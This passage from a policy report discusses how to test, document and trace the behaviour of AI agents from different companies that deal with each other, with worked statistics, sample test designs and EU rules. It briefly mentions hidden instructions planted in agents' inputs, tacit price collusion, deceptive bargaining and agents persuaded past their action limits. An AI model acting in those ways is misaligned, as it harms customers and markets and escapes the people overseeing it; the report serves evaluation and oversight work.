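All four views rely on tests. A provider that follows the AI Act, a body that certifies single agents and a marketplace operator all need to find out how an agent behaves before it does business. Testing before release matters even more when agents deal with each other by email, because no operator can step in.

The disagreement is over whether to test models individually or together. A propensity test measures one model's tendency toward a behavior such as collusion. An interaction test has two or more agents act together and scores the joint outcome. The EU's Code of Practice lists collusion among the propensities that signatories must consider, but a low score on a collusion test helps a customer only if it predicts how the model will behave with agents that other companies built.

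### The case for each kind of test

Propensity tests are cheap and repeatable, and a provider can run them without anyone's permission. In the late-delivery example, the purchasing agent's provider could write a script that plays a seller, use the word "deadline" ambiguously in 1,000 orders, and count how often the agent asks what it means. The script behaves the same way every time, so a large change in that count must come from the purchasing agent. An agent that reliably asks the script will probably also ask sellers' agents that its provider has never seen.

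Research on agent markets gives this argument some support. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which agents acting for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The buying agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. A provider could discover this bias by sending its buying agent three scripted offers in a different order each time.

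But if buying agents take the first offer, sellers gain more from replying quickly than from improving their price or quality, so the market could get worse as sellers adapt. A propensity test of the buying agent alone would reveal the bias but not how much worse the market could get. Even the simulation could not measure that, because its agents did not learn from earlier deals.

Propensity tests also find only the problems a tester thought to look for. A tester has to suspect that "deadline" is ambiguous before writing a script about it. An interaction test could reveal the misunderstanding by accident, because the seller's agent would use its own company's definition.

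Reid and colleagues add that an agent's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, depend on the conditions in which it works. A pricing agent might compete hard with one rival and settle into high prices with another. The less a tester knows about those conditions, the more they have to rely on the agent's capabilities, meaning what it can do. Capability is a poor substitute here because an agent that can ask about an ambiguous term may still not ask.

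### Measuring what the interaction adds

A joint failure rate means little on its own, because the agents might have failed just as often separately. To measure what the interaction adds, a tester can subtract the failures that the agents' separate results would predict:

excess failure rate = joint failure rate − [1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)]

Here p1 and p2 are the two agents' failure rates when the tester runs each one alone. Multiplying (1 − p1) by (1 − p2) gives the chance that neither fails, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one does.

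In a hypothetical example, a purchasing agent and a seller's agent each fail on 2% of orders when tested alone, but 9% of orders fail when the two deal with each other. The chance that neither fails is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, so the separate results predict that about 4% of orders would fail. The interaction therefore adds about 5 percentage points.

That estimate needs many runs. With 1,000 runs of each agent alone and 1,000 of the pair, the 95% confidence interval for the excess would be about 3 to 7 points. With 100 runs of each, it would be about −2 to 12, so the tester could not tell whether the interaction added anything.

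The formula assumes that a failure by one agent makes a failure by the other neither more nor less likely. This may be wrong if both agents run on the same model or find the same orders difficult. The assumption makes little difference in the example. The prediction would be 2% if the two agents always failed on the same orders and 4% if they never did, so the excess would be between 5 and 7 percentage points.

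The independence assumption matters much more when failures are common. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of single agents with four kinds of hazard planted in their surroundings, including hidden instructions in the records they read. Together, the hazards reduced the agents' pass rate by 38.2 points, compared with 67.3 points for the sum of their separate effects. All 16 models did better than independence would predict. If two agents' failures overlapped as much as this, the formula would predict too many joint failures and could hide harm that the interaction added.

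The tester also has to decide what it means to test an agent "alone" when the task needs two. *The Collaboration Gap* gave two agents half of a maze map each. It also tested a single agent with both halves, which gave that agent the same information as the pair. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a test with a scripted seller that defines every term as the manufacturer does.

This approach does not work for every risk. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, classifies failures by whether they stay the same, shrink or disappear when the tester removes the interaction. Collusion exists only between agents, so there is no solo rate to subtract. A tester would have to compare one group of interacting agents with another, such as two new pricing agents with two known to compete.

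The excess can also be negative, because one agent may catch another's mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that groups of agents using different models did better on logic problems than groups using only the best model, by up to 14 percentage points with eight agents. These agents voted on or debated a shared answer, which makes mistakes easier to correct than in a purchase, where each side relies on its own records.

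### Too many combinations

A market with 20 agent products has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If a pair completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 runs. Testing every pair this way would take 570,000 runs, and testing every group of three would take about 3.4 million. Each time one product is updated, retesting its 19 pairs would take another 57,000 runs.

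A rule that allows no failures would also reject many good pairs. A pair that fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the limit, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. A regulator could allow one failure and keep the same limit, but each pair would then need about 4,700 runs.

The cost of computing may be less of an obstacle than you would expect from these numbers. *The Collaboration Gap* explains that each new turn in a conversation costs more than the last, because the model has to process all the earlier messages again. With 50 messages of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), one run involves about 245,000 tokens of input, and all 570,000 runs would involve about 140 billion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $140,000, which a large provider could afford.

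As Reid and colleagues say, larger systems can become prohibitively expensive to test, because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents. A simulated purchase that lasts for days and involves many tools would also cost far more than 50 short messages. But access is probably the more immediate problem. A provider doesn't have test copies of the other 19 products, and any of them might change next week.

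### Choosing which agents to test with

Testers therefore have to sample. One option is to run every pair the same small number of times. If 16 runs per pair, or about 3,000 altogether, produced no failures, testers could conclude that the average failure rate across the market was below about 1 in 1,000. But any particular pair could still have a failure rate of up to 17%. The average might be enough for a marketplace operator, but not for the manufacturer if its regular supplier used an agent that worked badly with its own.

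Another option is for every provider to test against the same set of agents, called reference counterparties, so that customers could compare providers' results. With five of them, a provider would need 15,000 runs to apply the 1-in-1,000 limit to each pairing. Providers might tune their agents to these five, so whoever maintains the set could keep some of its agents secret and replace them regularly.

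Regular replacement would also help with a problem Reid and colleagues describe. A booking agent may pass its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents, then six months later face dozens competing for the same places. They recommend updating the test environment periodically and comparing the agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, which shows whether the agent itself has changed.

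When a provider has no access to other companies' agents, it can simulate a range of plausible ones. It might, for example, build seller agents that are slow, stubborn or badly configured and pick from them at random. Reid and colleagues suggest that a provider could also use copies of its own agent. They consider any such simulation weaker than joint testing.

Testing an agent against copies of itself is particularly doubtful. In the maze experiment, the odds of any disagreement between two copies of a model were 0.60 times the odds between different models. A provider that runs only this kind of test is therefore likely to underestimate conflict.

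A tester can put the agents under stress whichever counterparties it chooses. Two buyers might compete for the same stock, or a manager might tell the purchasing agent to save money when the cheapest delivery would arrive late. Reid and colleagues also recommend introducing faults, such as delayed replies, contradictory results from tools and agents that suddenly become unavailable. The tester then measures whether the system stops the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers from it.

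Stress tests find weaknesses in fewer runs, but they overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Suppose agents fail on 10% of orders where they compete for stock and 0.1% of other orders. If they compete on one order in 20, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. To calculate this, the tester has to know how often agents compete for stock, and perhaps only the marketplace operator or the deployers know that.

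### Experiments with models from different providers

*The Collaboration Gap* is one of the most direct published tests of how models from different providers work together. Two agents had to agree on every move through a six-by-six maze within 50 turns, with no set format for their messages. The researchers tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves. For the mixed pairs, they selected models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and ran each pairing at least 50 times.

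Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than the two did together. A provider therefore can't safely treat its model's score with a copy as the minimum for mixed pairs. But some mixed pairs did well. xAI's Grok 3 mini scored high with a copy of itself and nearly as high with other companies' models, and it challenged wrong moves when a weaker partner proposed them. Claude Sonnet 4 paired with either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 scored higher than any of the three did with a copy of itself, although the difference was within the margin of error.

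One failure in the experiment closely resembled the late delivery. An agent gave positions in the maze as row and then column, while its partner read them as column and then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so the misunderstanding wasn't immediately clear. Both agents ran on Grok 3, which suggests that buying every agent from one provider would not prevent such mistakes.

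These results come from 2025 models solving mazes with partners that always had the same goal. Fifty runs are too few to rule out rare failures, since a pairing with no failures in 50 runs could still fail about 6% of the time. An OpenAI model graded the conversations, but the researchers repeated the grading with other models, including one from Google, and found no significant bias. The experiment is good evidence that solo scores can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often commercial agents fail together.

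Researchers have also mixed models in negotiation experiments, where the agents' goals conflict. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had agents built on different companies' models bargain as buyers and sellers. Some models got their users considerably better deals than others, and some buying agents went over budget. A provider could test for overspending with a scripted seller. Predicting the price its agent would get would be harder, because that depends on how well the other side bargains.

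The Microsoft simulation was much larger, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, but Bansal and colleagues report its results model by model, so it doesn't show what happens when one provider's buying agent meets another provider's selling agent. It does show that an agent's known bias can cause unexpected harm in a larger market. When buying agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they bought minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

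Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses. They also suspect that the agents' preference for early offers made this worse, because offers from unsuitable businesses sometimes arrived first. A provider that had tested for this preference with three scripted offers would have found it but could easily have underestimated the losses.

Much of the other evidence comes from groups in which every agent runs on the same model. GovSim, where agents overused a shared resource, used such groups in its main experiments, as did Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's work on pricing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also used them, testing eight models in groups of ten agents over 20 rounds on a task where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while its more capable o3 achieved only 17%.

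The researchers found almost no correlation between general capability and cooperation, but they tested only eight models, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. In *The Collaboration Tax*, by contrast, the weakest of eleven models lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate, and stronger models lost less. The results may differ because the tasks did, since finding a joint solution probably depends more on capability than sharing information does. A provider cannot assume that a more capable model will cooperate better on every kind of task.

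Interaction can also make agents less careful with information. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) examined agents together with the software that runs them, and found more breaches of safety boundaries when several agents worked together than when one worked alone. Most of the information-sharing breaches leaked sensitive content to a permitted recipient, so a test that checked only whether the recipient was permitted would have missed them. However, the study did not test competing companies' agents.

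*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports an experiment that combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B. The experiment tested deliberate misuse, so it doesn't help settle whether tests can predict what agents from different providers do together.

### What safety benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a common scoring method. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for the safety of agents' behaviour, up from two in 2023. One of its ten risk categories covers multi-agent risks such as collusion, cascading failures and leaks between agents.

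They also tested twelve models on four of these benchmarks to see whether the same models ranked as safest on each. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is consistent with chance. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the benchmarks covered harmful requests, hidden instructions and the pursuit of goals by improper means, and a model can resist one danger well and another badly. But if a safety score doesn't even predict the same model's ranking on another single-agent test, there is little reason to expect it to predict how the model behaves with an unfamiliar partner.

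None of the four benchmarks in this comparison belonged to the multi-agent category, so the comparison can't show whether interaction tests agree with one another, and they may well not. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works on evaluating multi-agent security, and the open problems they list include isolating interaction effects and a lack of comparable measures. A benchmark with several agents can easily measure a weakness that each agent already had alone. For a regulator, the number of benchmarks labelled "multi-agent" is therefore a poor guide to how much is known about multi-agent risk.

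### Joint evaluation

Joint evaluation is an interaction test in which several organisations enter their own agents into a shared environment. This avoids much of the guesswork involved in simulating other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues propose that shared frameworks, such as a marketplace's terms, require participants to join these evaluations and provide a test environment that closely resembles real use. Participants would share the results.

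Reid and colleagues argue that tacit collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only when agents pursue truly different goals, so copies set up by one company may not reveal them. A suitable test environment would therefore have to let outside organisations register their own agents and run long enough for the behaviour to develop. They describe methods for this kind of testing as an active area of research and point to Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

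*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which outside participants submitted agents for social situations where interests partly conflict, such as negotiations. The organisers simulated these situations with software called Concordia and tested whether agents could find mutual benefits with varied partners in unfamiliar situations. The agents did particularly badly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The contest shows that an organiser can test agents from many developers in one environment. But its entrants were not companies protecting commercial products, so it doesn't show that competing providers would take part.

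Government tests have not yet filled this gap. In 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes held a joint exercise on testing agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The institutes worked on the methods together but tested each agent separately, so different providers' agents never interacted. The same is true when laboratories test each other's models one at a time. A national facility such as China's Trusted Agent Testbed would provide joint evaluation only if it tested different companies' agents in the same run.

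In the EU, the pilots that Nugteren wants could run in a multi-provider sandbox. The AI Act already provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision. A multi-provider version would let several companies test their agents against each other. Under Article 57, authorities do not fine a participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, although the participant remains liable for damage to others. That protection could make companies more willing to run tests that their agents may fail.

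The authority also writes an exit report on the results, which an auditor could use as evidence. But the report is confidential unless the provider and the authority agree to publish it. For joint tests, the authority would also need rules on which participants may see the results, because a failed order might reveal a weakness in a competitor's agent. A sandbox would cover only the providers that applied, which might be the most careful ones.

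### A sample test for the three-provider purchase

An interaction test can meet the same four-part standard as any other checkable requirement. The example below is for a purchasing agent that deals with a seller's agent and a delivery agent. Its numbers are illustrative.

| What the requirement must fix | Sample interaction test |
|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The joint outcome when the purchasing agent buys through five reference seller agents and four reference delivery agents, supplied by at least three other providers |
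| Procedure | Before each release, an independent laboratory runs 150 orders with each of the 20 seller and delivery combinations. In half of the orders, the seller's system treats "deadline" as the dispatch date. In a third, another buyer competes for the cheapest stock. On-time delivery is always possible |
| Record | The laboratory keeps all messages, agent versions, definitions of "deadline" and simulated arrival dates for two years |
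| Pass mark | The purchasing agent commits to a late delivery in at most 20 of the 3,000 orders, and in at most 5 of the 150 with any one combination. It also completes at least 2,700 orders on time |

The last condition is necessary because an agent could avoid every late delivery by never buying anything, or by asking questions until the seller gave up.

If the orders are independent, an agent that commits to late deliveries 0.5% of the time has about a 92% chance of staying within the limit of 20, while one that does so 1% of the time has less than a 4% chance. The separate limit for each combination keeps good results with most sellers from hiding a serious problem with one. It would catch a combination that fails 10% of the time in almost every test, but one that fails 5% of the time in only about three tests out of four.

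The laboratory should use simple software to compare the arrival date with the buyer's date. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends such fixed checks for hard rules, because language models used as judges can favour fluent explanations. It also recommends recording which agent, tool or message caused a violation. A language model might still help to sort the failed orders by likely cause, but two auditors could agree on whether the agent passed even if they disagreed about the model's sorting.

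The laboratory also has to check that the ambiguity reached the purchasing agent. If a seller's agent restates the order as "arrives on 14 May", the purchasing agent has nothing left to clarify, and its success is little evidence of how it handles ambiguous terms. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* recommends separating whether an agent encountered a hazard from how it responded, which the laboratory can do here using the record of messages.

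To find out why orders failed, the laboratory could give both sides the same definition of "deadline" and repeat the orders with the same agents. If the failures disappeared, the mismatch in definitions would be the likely cause. If they continued, the laboratory could replace one agent at a time. Where several products can play the same part, it could assign them to roles at random. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) did this with four developers' models so that one model's peculiarities did not bias the results.

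The sample test would probably have caught the late delivery, but only because its designer knew about the two meanings of "deadline". The reference sellers should also keep their own companies' definitions of other terms, so that the test can find misunderstandings nobody has thought of. The test examines only the purchasing agent. The seller's agent could also have asked what "deadline" meant, so its provider would need a similar test with the roles reversed.

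### A result that would favour single-agent tests

Supporters of single-agent tests could win this argument by correctly predicting how often pairs of agents fail. Researchers would test each of 20 commercial products alone and publish a predicted failure rate for every pair. They would then run perhaps 40 of the pairs, some chosen at random and some they expected to be the worst, under both ordinary and stressful conditions.

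The researchers would have to show that any excess was too small to matter. Finding no significant excess would not be enough, because a small test often finds nothing. If the limit on the excess were one percentage point, and each agent failed about 2% of the time alone, they would need about 6,500 runs of each agent and each pair. This would give them a 90% chance of showing that the excess was below this limit if the interaction added nothing. The whole study would take about 390,000 runs under ordinary conditions and as many again under stressful ones.

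To test for collusion, the researchers would have to predict prices instead of failure rates. They could test each pricing agent against a scripted rival that matches price cuts and follows price rises, then predict which agents would keep prices high in a market with real competitors. If the predictions stayed accurate for new products and after updates, a regulator would have little reason to require interaction tests as well.

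The results might also differ by situation. If single-agent tests predicted ordinary orders well but failed when buyers competed for stock, a regulator could require interaction tests only for agents that compete with others for limited resources. That would exempt many scheduling and customer-service agents and make the remaining tests much easier to organise.

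## What providers can document about interactions they do not control

A provider's tests of its agent help customers only if the provider documents the results. Nugteren objects that no provider can document behaviour that depends on someone else's agent. This objection therefore matters to deployers too, because they cannot demand or verify a property that nobody documents. In the late-delivery example, the manufacturer could not have chosen among sellers' agents by how they handle ambiguous terms if no provider had recorded how its agent handles them.

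As in the recruitment case, providers can avoid part of this difficulty by describing their own systems. If each provider had written down what "deadline" meant in its system, anyone who read both documents could have predicted the late delivery.

This works less well for the hospital shortage. Every provider could have written that its agent orders a little extra when stock runs low, and each hospital would probably have thought this sensible. Somebody would have had to read the documents for the distributor's agent and the hospitals' agents together to see the feedback loop.

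### The four fields that Nugteren proposes

Nugteren wants providers to document how an agent behaves under competitive and cooperative pressure, which communication protocols it uses, and the limits on its actions. She also wants them to state explicitly where they have done no multi-agent testing. Her brief doesn't specify what evidence should support these items, so the table below lists some possibilities.

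| Field | Evidence an auditor would ask for | An entry that informs nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under pressure | The scenarios, the versions of all the agents, the number of runs and the joint outcomes, in enough detail to repeat a sample | "The agent negotiates fairly and works well with partners" |
| Protocols | The protocol versions, the results of a conformance test, and definitions of business terms such as "deadline" | "Supports A2A" |
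| Limits on actions | The permission settings and the results of attempts to exceed each limit | "The agent acts only within its authority" |
| Missing tests | A list of the outside agents tested and the situations left out, which the auditor compares with the provider's test files | "We have not tested every possible environment" |

"Pressure" is the vaguest of these terms. A seller's agent may behave well when it has 5,000 units in stock and one buyer wants 500, but promise the same units to two buyers when stock is short. A provider that reported only the average result could hide that failure among many easy orders. So guidance would have to name the scenarios, and providers would have to report results for each one separately.

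The entry should state what enforces each limit on an agent's actions. If the payment system rejects every order above €50,000, the limit holds whatever a counterparty agent writes. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, a persistent counterparty may talk the agent out of it. An auditor could check this by having a test agent try to persuade the agent 100 times. If persuasion worked 3% of the time, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

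The statement about missing tests takes the least work to produce and may be the most useful. The usual wording, that the provider has not tested every environment, is worthless because it is true of every provider. A list of the outside agents tested, with versions and dates, is much harder to fill with vague language, and even a blank list is informative. But a provider that admits it has tested nothing looks worse than a competitor that stays silent, so voluntary statements would probably come mostly from providers with good results.

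### What developers publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on disclosure. It records what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. The index has eight fields per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no information for 135 of these 240 fields. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight.

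The Index has no category devoted to tests with other companies' agents among its six, so it gives no disclosure rate for such tests. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, so they can have published internal safety tests involving another company's agent for at most five. Developers may give customers more information under contract, which researchers who rely on public sources would miss. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but got substantive comments on only four agents.

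The gaps are largest where interactions with other companies' agents seem most likely. Enterprise agents, which automate business tasks, lacked information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. All six agents that supported the A2A protocol were enterprise agents.

System cards, the reports that laboratories publish about a system's tests and risks, are the obvious place for interaction results. Staufer and colleagues say that the cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. They found cards specific to an agent, rather than its underlying model, for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In one case study, however, they mention only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so the count is debatable.

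Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for policy violations, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, dangerous weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomy. Their list does not include dealing with other companies' agents. All three laboratories have released newer products since the end of 2025, and their later cards may report more. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents.

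A report on the model alone can also mislead a buyer, because the tools, memory and permissions around the model affect what an agent does. Nine of the 30 products let users choose among models from several providers, so a test of one of these products is of little use unless the tester records which model it used. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, selects an OpenAI model automatically. HubSpot cannot anticipate how each business will use the agents it builds, and the business cannot inspect the model, so neither could fill in all of Nugteren's fields alone.

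### The EU's form for models

The European Commission already offers model providers a standard form in the Code of Practice's Transparency chapter. The *Model Documentation Form* marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Providers should give these companies the items meant for them without waiting for a request, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs and give a legal basis.

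According to The Decoder, the form covers the model's architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. A provider could describe all of these without connecting the model to another company's agent. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* gives a good reason to add interaction results, because its recitals recognise that companies building on a model need to understand it well enough to integrate it and meet their own legal duties. But the form is not intended for deployers, so the manufacturer would still depend on its system provider to pass the information on.

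### What an agent card declares

The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* explains that other agents read an A2A agent card to decide whether the agent it describes suits a task and how to contact it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include a name, a description, a version number, web addresses for contact, technical capabilities, accepted formats and a list of skills. Naming the company responsible is optional, and the card has no field for the underlying model, test results or limits on the agent's actions.

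Only an agent that receives requests has to publish a card. In the late delivery case, the seller's agent would need one but the buyer's agent would not, so the seller would know even less about the buyer's agent than the buyer knew about the seller's.

The protocol allows extensions, and an agent can require anyone who contacts it to support one. A trade association could use this to add Nugteren's fields without changing the protocol. For example, a seller's agent could refuse to deal with a purchasing agent that does not support the association's definitions of delivery terms.

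Almost everything on a card is a claim by whoever wrote it. The specification's sample card says a fictional route planner can calculate optimal routes, but has no place to show how often it succeeds. Providers may sign their cards digitally. A valid signature is evidence that the card comes from the provider it names and hasn't been altered since it was signed, but not that its claims are true.

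According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, its Agent Registry compares each uploaded card with the official format and rejects files larger than 10 kilobytes. This confirms that other software can read the card, but not that the agent can do what the card claims. A buyer could easily assume that "validated" next to an agent's name means both.

Verifying an agent's properties requires examining the agent itself. Nugteren suggests that independent certifiers could confirm which tools an agent can access, how autonomous it is and how it handles data, so that counterparties can decide whether to deal with it. The certifier would also have to publish enough for others to judge its work. HubSpot reports that a security firm, PacketLabs, tested Breeze for vulnerabilities, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. Even if an auditor confirmed that the test took place,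 a customer would learn almost nothing about the agent.

### A sample record for the seller's agent

The invented record below combines Nugteren's fields with a note on who stands behind each entry. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Entry | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sales agent 4.2 on model B, version of 10 March 2026 | Provider's statement |
| Date of record | 3 April 2026, with a full review due by 3 October 2026 | Provider's statement |
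| Actions | Quotes prices, accepts orders up to €50,000 and books deliveries. Cannot cancel an accepted order | Laboratory test of the €50,000 limit, otherwise provider's statement |
| Protocol | A2A 1.0 | Laboratory conformance test |
| Terms | "Deadline" means the day on which the goods leave the warehouse | Provider's statement |
| Tested against | Purchasing agent 2.1 on model A (version of 2 February 2026), purchasing agent 7.0 on model D (version of 20 January 2026) and delivery agent 1.8 on model C (version of 15 February 2026) | Laboratory's test files |
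| Cooperative pressure | 600 orders with ample stock. In 6 of them the goods left the warehouse after the deadline | Laboratory test |
| Competitive pressure | 200 trials in which both purchasing agents wanted the last units. In 14 of them the agent promised the same units to both | Laboratory test |
| Not tested | Buyers that define order fields differently, more than two buyers at once, negotiations longer than a day, and other delivery agents | Provider's statement |

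The definition of "deadline" is the entry that could have prevented the late delivery. Reporting the 594 punctual orders would not have helped, because the laboratory counted an order as punctual if the goods left the warehouse in time. Those tests would have missed the misunderstanding even if the manufacturer's purchasing agent had taken part. The line on untested cases would at least have warned the manufacturer that nobody had tested buyers that defined the word differently.

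The sample size matters when a buyer compares two records. Six late orders in 600 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.2%, so an agent with nine late orders would not be clearly worse. The 14 double promises are more worrying. A manufacturer that often buys scarce parts might ask that a person confirm the stock before it relies on the order.

The seller can also change the agent after the provider has written the record, for instance by raising the order limit to €80,000. The seller would then have to attach a page with its own settings, because the provider may not know about them.

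### Records that go out of date

Suppose the provider of purchasing agent 2.1 moves it to a newer version of model A on 20 April. The seller's record still describes the test accurately, but by the time the manufacturer places its order in May, the combination that the laboratory tested is no longer in use, and the seller's provider may not know about the change.

Records that name many agents go out of date quickly. If a record lists five outside agents, and each provider updates its agent at unpredictable times, averaging once every two months, the chance that all five are unchanged after a month is about 8%. Half of such records would be out of date in a little over a week.

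A rule that cancelled the record after every update would therefore be unworkable, and would encourage providers to test against as few agents as possible. Most updates probably don't change how an agent handles an order. A better rule would require the provider to repeat a small sample of the tests within, say, 30 days of learning about an update, and to keep the old result in the record with its date. An auditor could check this from the update notices and the test files.

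The provider first has to learn about the other agent's update. If that agent publishes an agent card, software could compare the card's version number with the one in the record. However, the number applies to the agent as a whole and the card has no field for the model, so if the other agent's provider replaced the model without changing the number, the card would not show it. The agent's memory could also change its behaviour, a form of the drift that Nannini and colleagues describe.

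### What deployers can ask for and list

Nugteren suggests headings for her procurement templates, such as "coordination safeguards", but they need more detail before a buyer can pass or fail a supplier on them. Under that heading, for example, a manufacturer could require the purchasing agent to ask for clarification when a date field has no agreed definition, and ask the provider to demonstrate this in 200 test orders before the manufacturer pays.

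A common template would help small companies most, because they may have to accept whatever the provider publishes, while a large manufacturer can insist on answers to its own questions. A provider could prepare one set of answers for thousands of customers, who could compare them with a competitor's. But a manufacturer buys only its own agent from the provider, so it could demand the record of the seller's agent only through its contract with the seller.

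Deployers also need to know which agents they have. An inventory lists a company's agents, what each can do and which systems it connects to. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend more on its field of use, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects than on its internal design. Their entry for a finance agent shows how specific an inventory can be. The agent extracts data from invoices, compares them with purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment, using accounting software and a connection to the bank.

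For multi-agent risk, the inventory needs another column listing the outside agents each agent deals with. When a supplier announces an update, the manufacturer can find the purchasing and finance agents it may affect and reread the relevant records. A registry such as Google Cloud's could store part of this list, but an agent that someone connected without registering it might not appear there. An auditor could look for omissions by comparing the inventory with the accounts and passwords the company has issued to software.

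### Box-ticking and trade secrets

Critics can reasonably object that companies would treat the nine-entry records as paperwork, and that compliance departments could copy them from one product to the next. Staufer and colleagues found that developers more often advertise general security and data protection certificates than evaluations of their agents. They warn of a mild form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles but only selected evidence.

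The best protection is to require entries that an auditor could show to be false. Nobody can disprove "works well with partners", but an auditor can repeat 50 of the 200 trials with scarce stock and check whether the double promises are much more common than the provider recorded. This requirement makes honest records more expensive to produce, which burdens small providers most. It would make sense to require the definitions and limits from every provider, but the laboratory tests only for agents that can make large or irreversible commitments.

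The trade-secret objection is strongest for behaviour under competitive pressure. If a record showed that the seller's agent usually drops its price by 8% after three refusals, purchasing agents would refuse three times to get the discount. The seller would lose money, but may have had no say in what the provider published. Detailed descriptions of failures could also help attackers.

But most of the sample record contains no such secret. A seller loses nothing if buyers know what "deadline" means, and hiding the definition could drive customers away. Providers can restrict the rest to particular readers, as the Model Documentation Form already does. A2A also allows an extended agent card that only authenticated clients can see. A provider could publish the terms, limits and untested cases, show failure rates to customers, and reserve the bargaining results for an auditor. With restricted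 access, however, outside researchers could no longer compare agents or notice that several providers had left out the same test.

### Whether deployers would act on the records

The records are worth the effort only if deployers act differently because of them, for example by choosing another agent, lowering a spending limit, or asking about a term before the first order. Neither download counts nor a survey in which managers say they value transparency would show whether they do.

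A randomised trial could test whether a full record of an agent changes the settings and choices of companies about to connect to it. Researchers would give one group of companies the full record, a second group a vague record of the same length, and a third group nothing. If 20% of companies normally tightened a setting before connecting and the full record raised this to 35%, the researchers would need about 140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The vague record is needed because any official-looking document might make people more careful or falsely reassure them.

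To check whether the changed decisions were also better, the researchers could follow the same companies for six months and count late deliveries, duplicate orders and disputes, although detecting rare failures would require a much larger trial. They could also include some records that reveal a serious problem, such as the double promises above, and some that do not. If companies tightened their settings equally for both, they would be reacting to the presence of a record rather than its content. If full and vague records led to the same choices, the critics would be right about box-ticking, and regulators should spend the money on tests or marketplace controls instead.

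## Whether a failure can be traced across company boundaries

Good documentation helps a company choose and set up an agent before a deal. After a failure, an investigator also needs records of what the agents did. These records support attribution, which means establishing which agents, and which responsible parties, caused an outcome.

To trace a failure across companies, an investigator needs an identifier that ties each agent to a responsible party, and a reference number that every company uses for the same interaction. Each participant also has to sign its records so that nobody can change them later without detection, and somebody has to join those records into one sequence. *Operational Identity* reports a similar argument by Hu and colleagues that separate component logs are not enough when harm comes from a combination that no single party designed.

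### From an agent to a responsible company

A product name such as "Sales agent 4.2" is a poor identifier, because hundreds of sellers may run the same product with different settings. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for agent instances. An instance is one copy that works for a particular user, with its own memory, tools and history.

The identifier also has to lead to a person or company accountable for the agent. Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for verifying who that person or company is and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when needed, such as for a legal claim, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

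Existing login systems can help trace an agent's actions within a single service. When a purchasing agent logs in to a seller's website, it gets an access token that ties its actions to an account. But the token works only for that service, and it can't link the agent's activity across several sellers or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. If one faulty agent sent duplicate orders to three sellers, the sellers could not tell from their tokens that the orders came from the same agent. Internet addresses don't reliably identify the agent either, because they can change and several users may share one.

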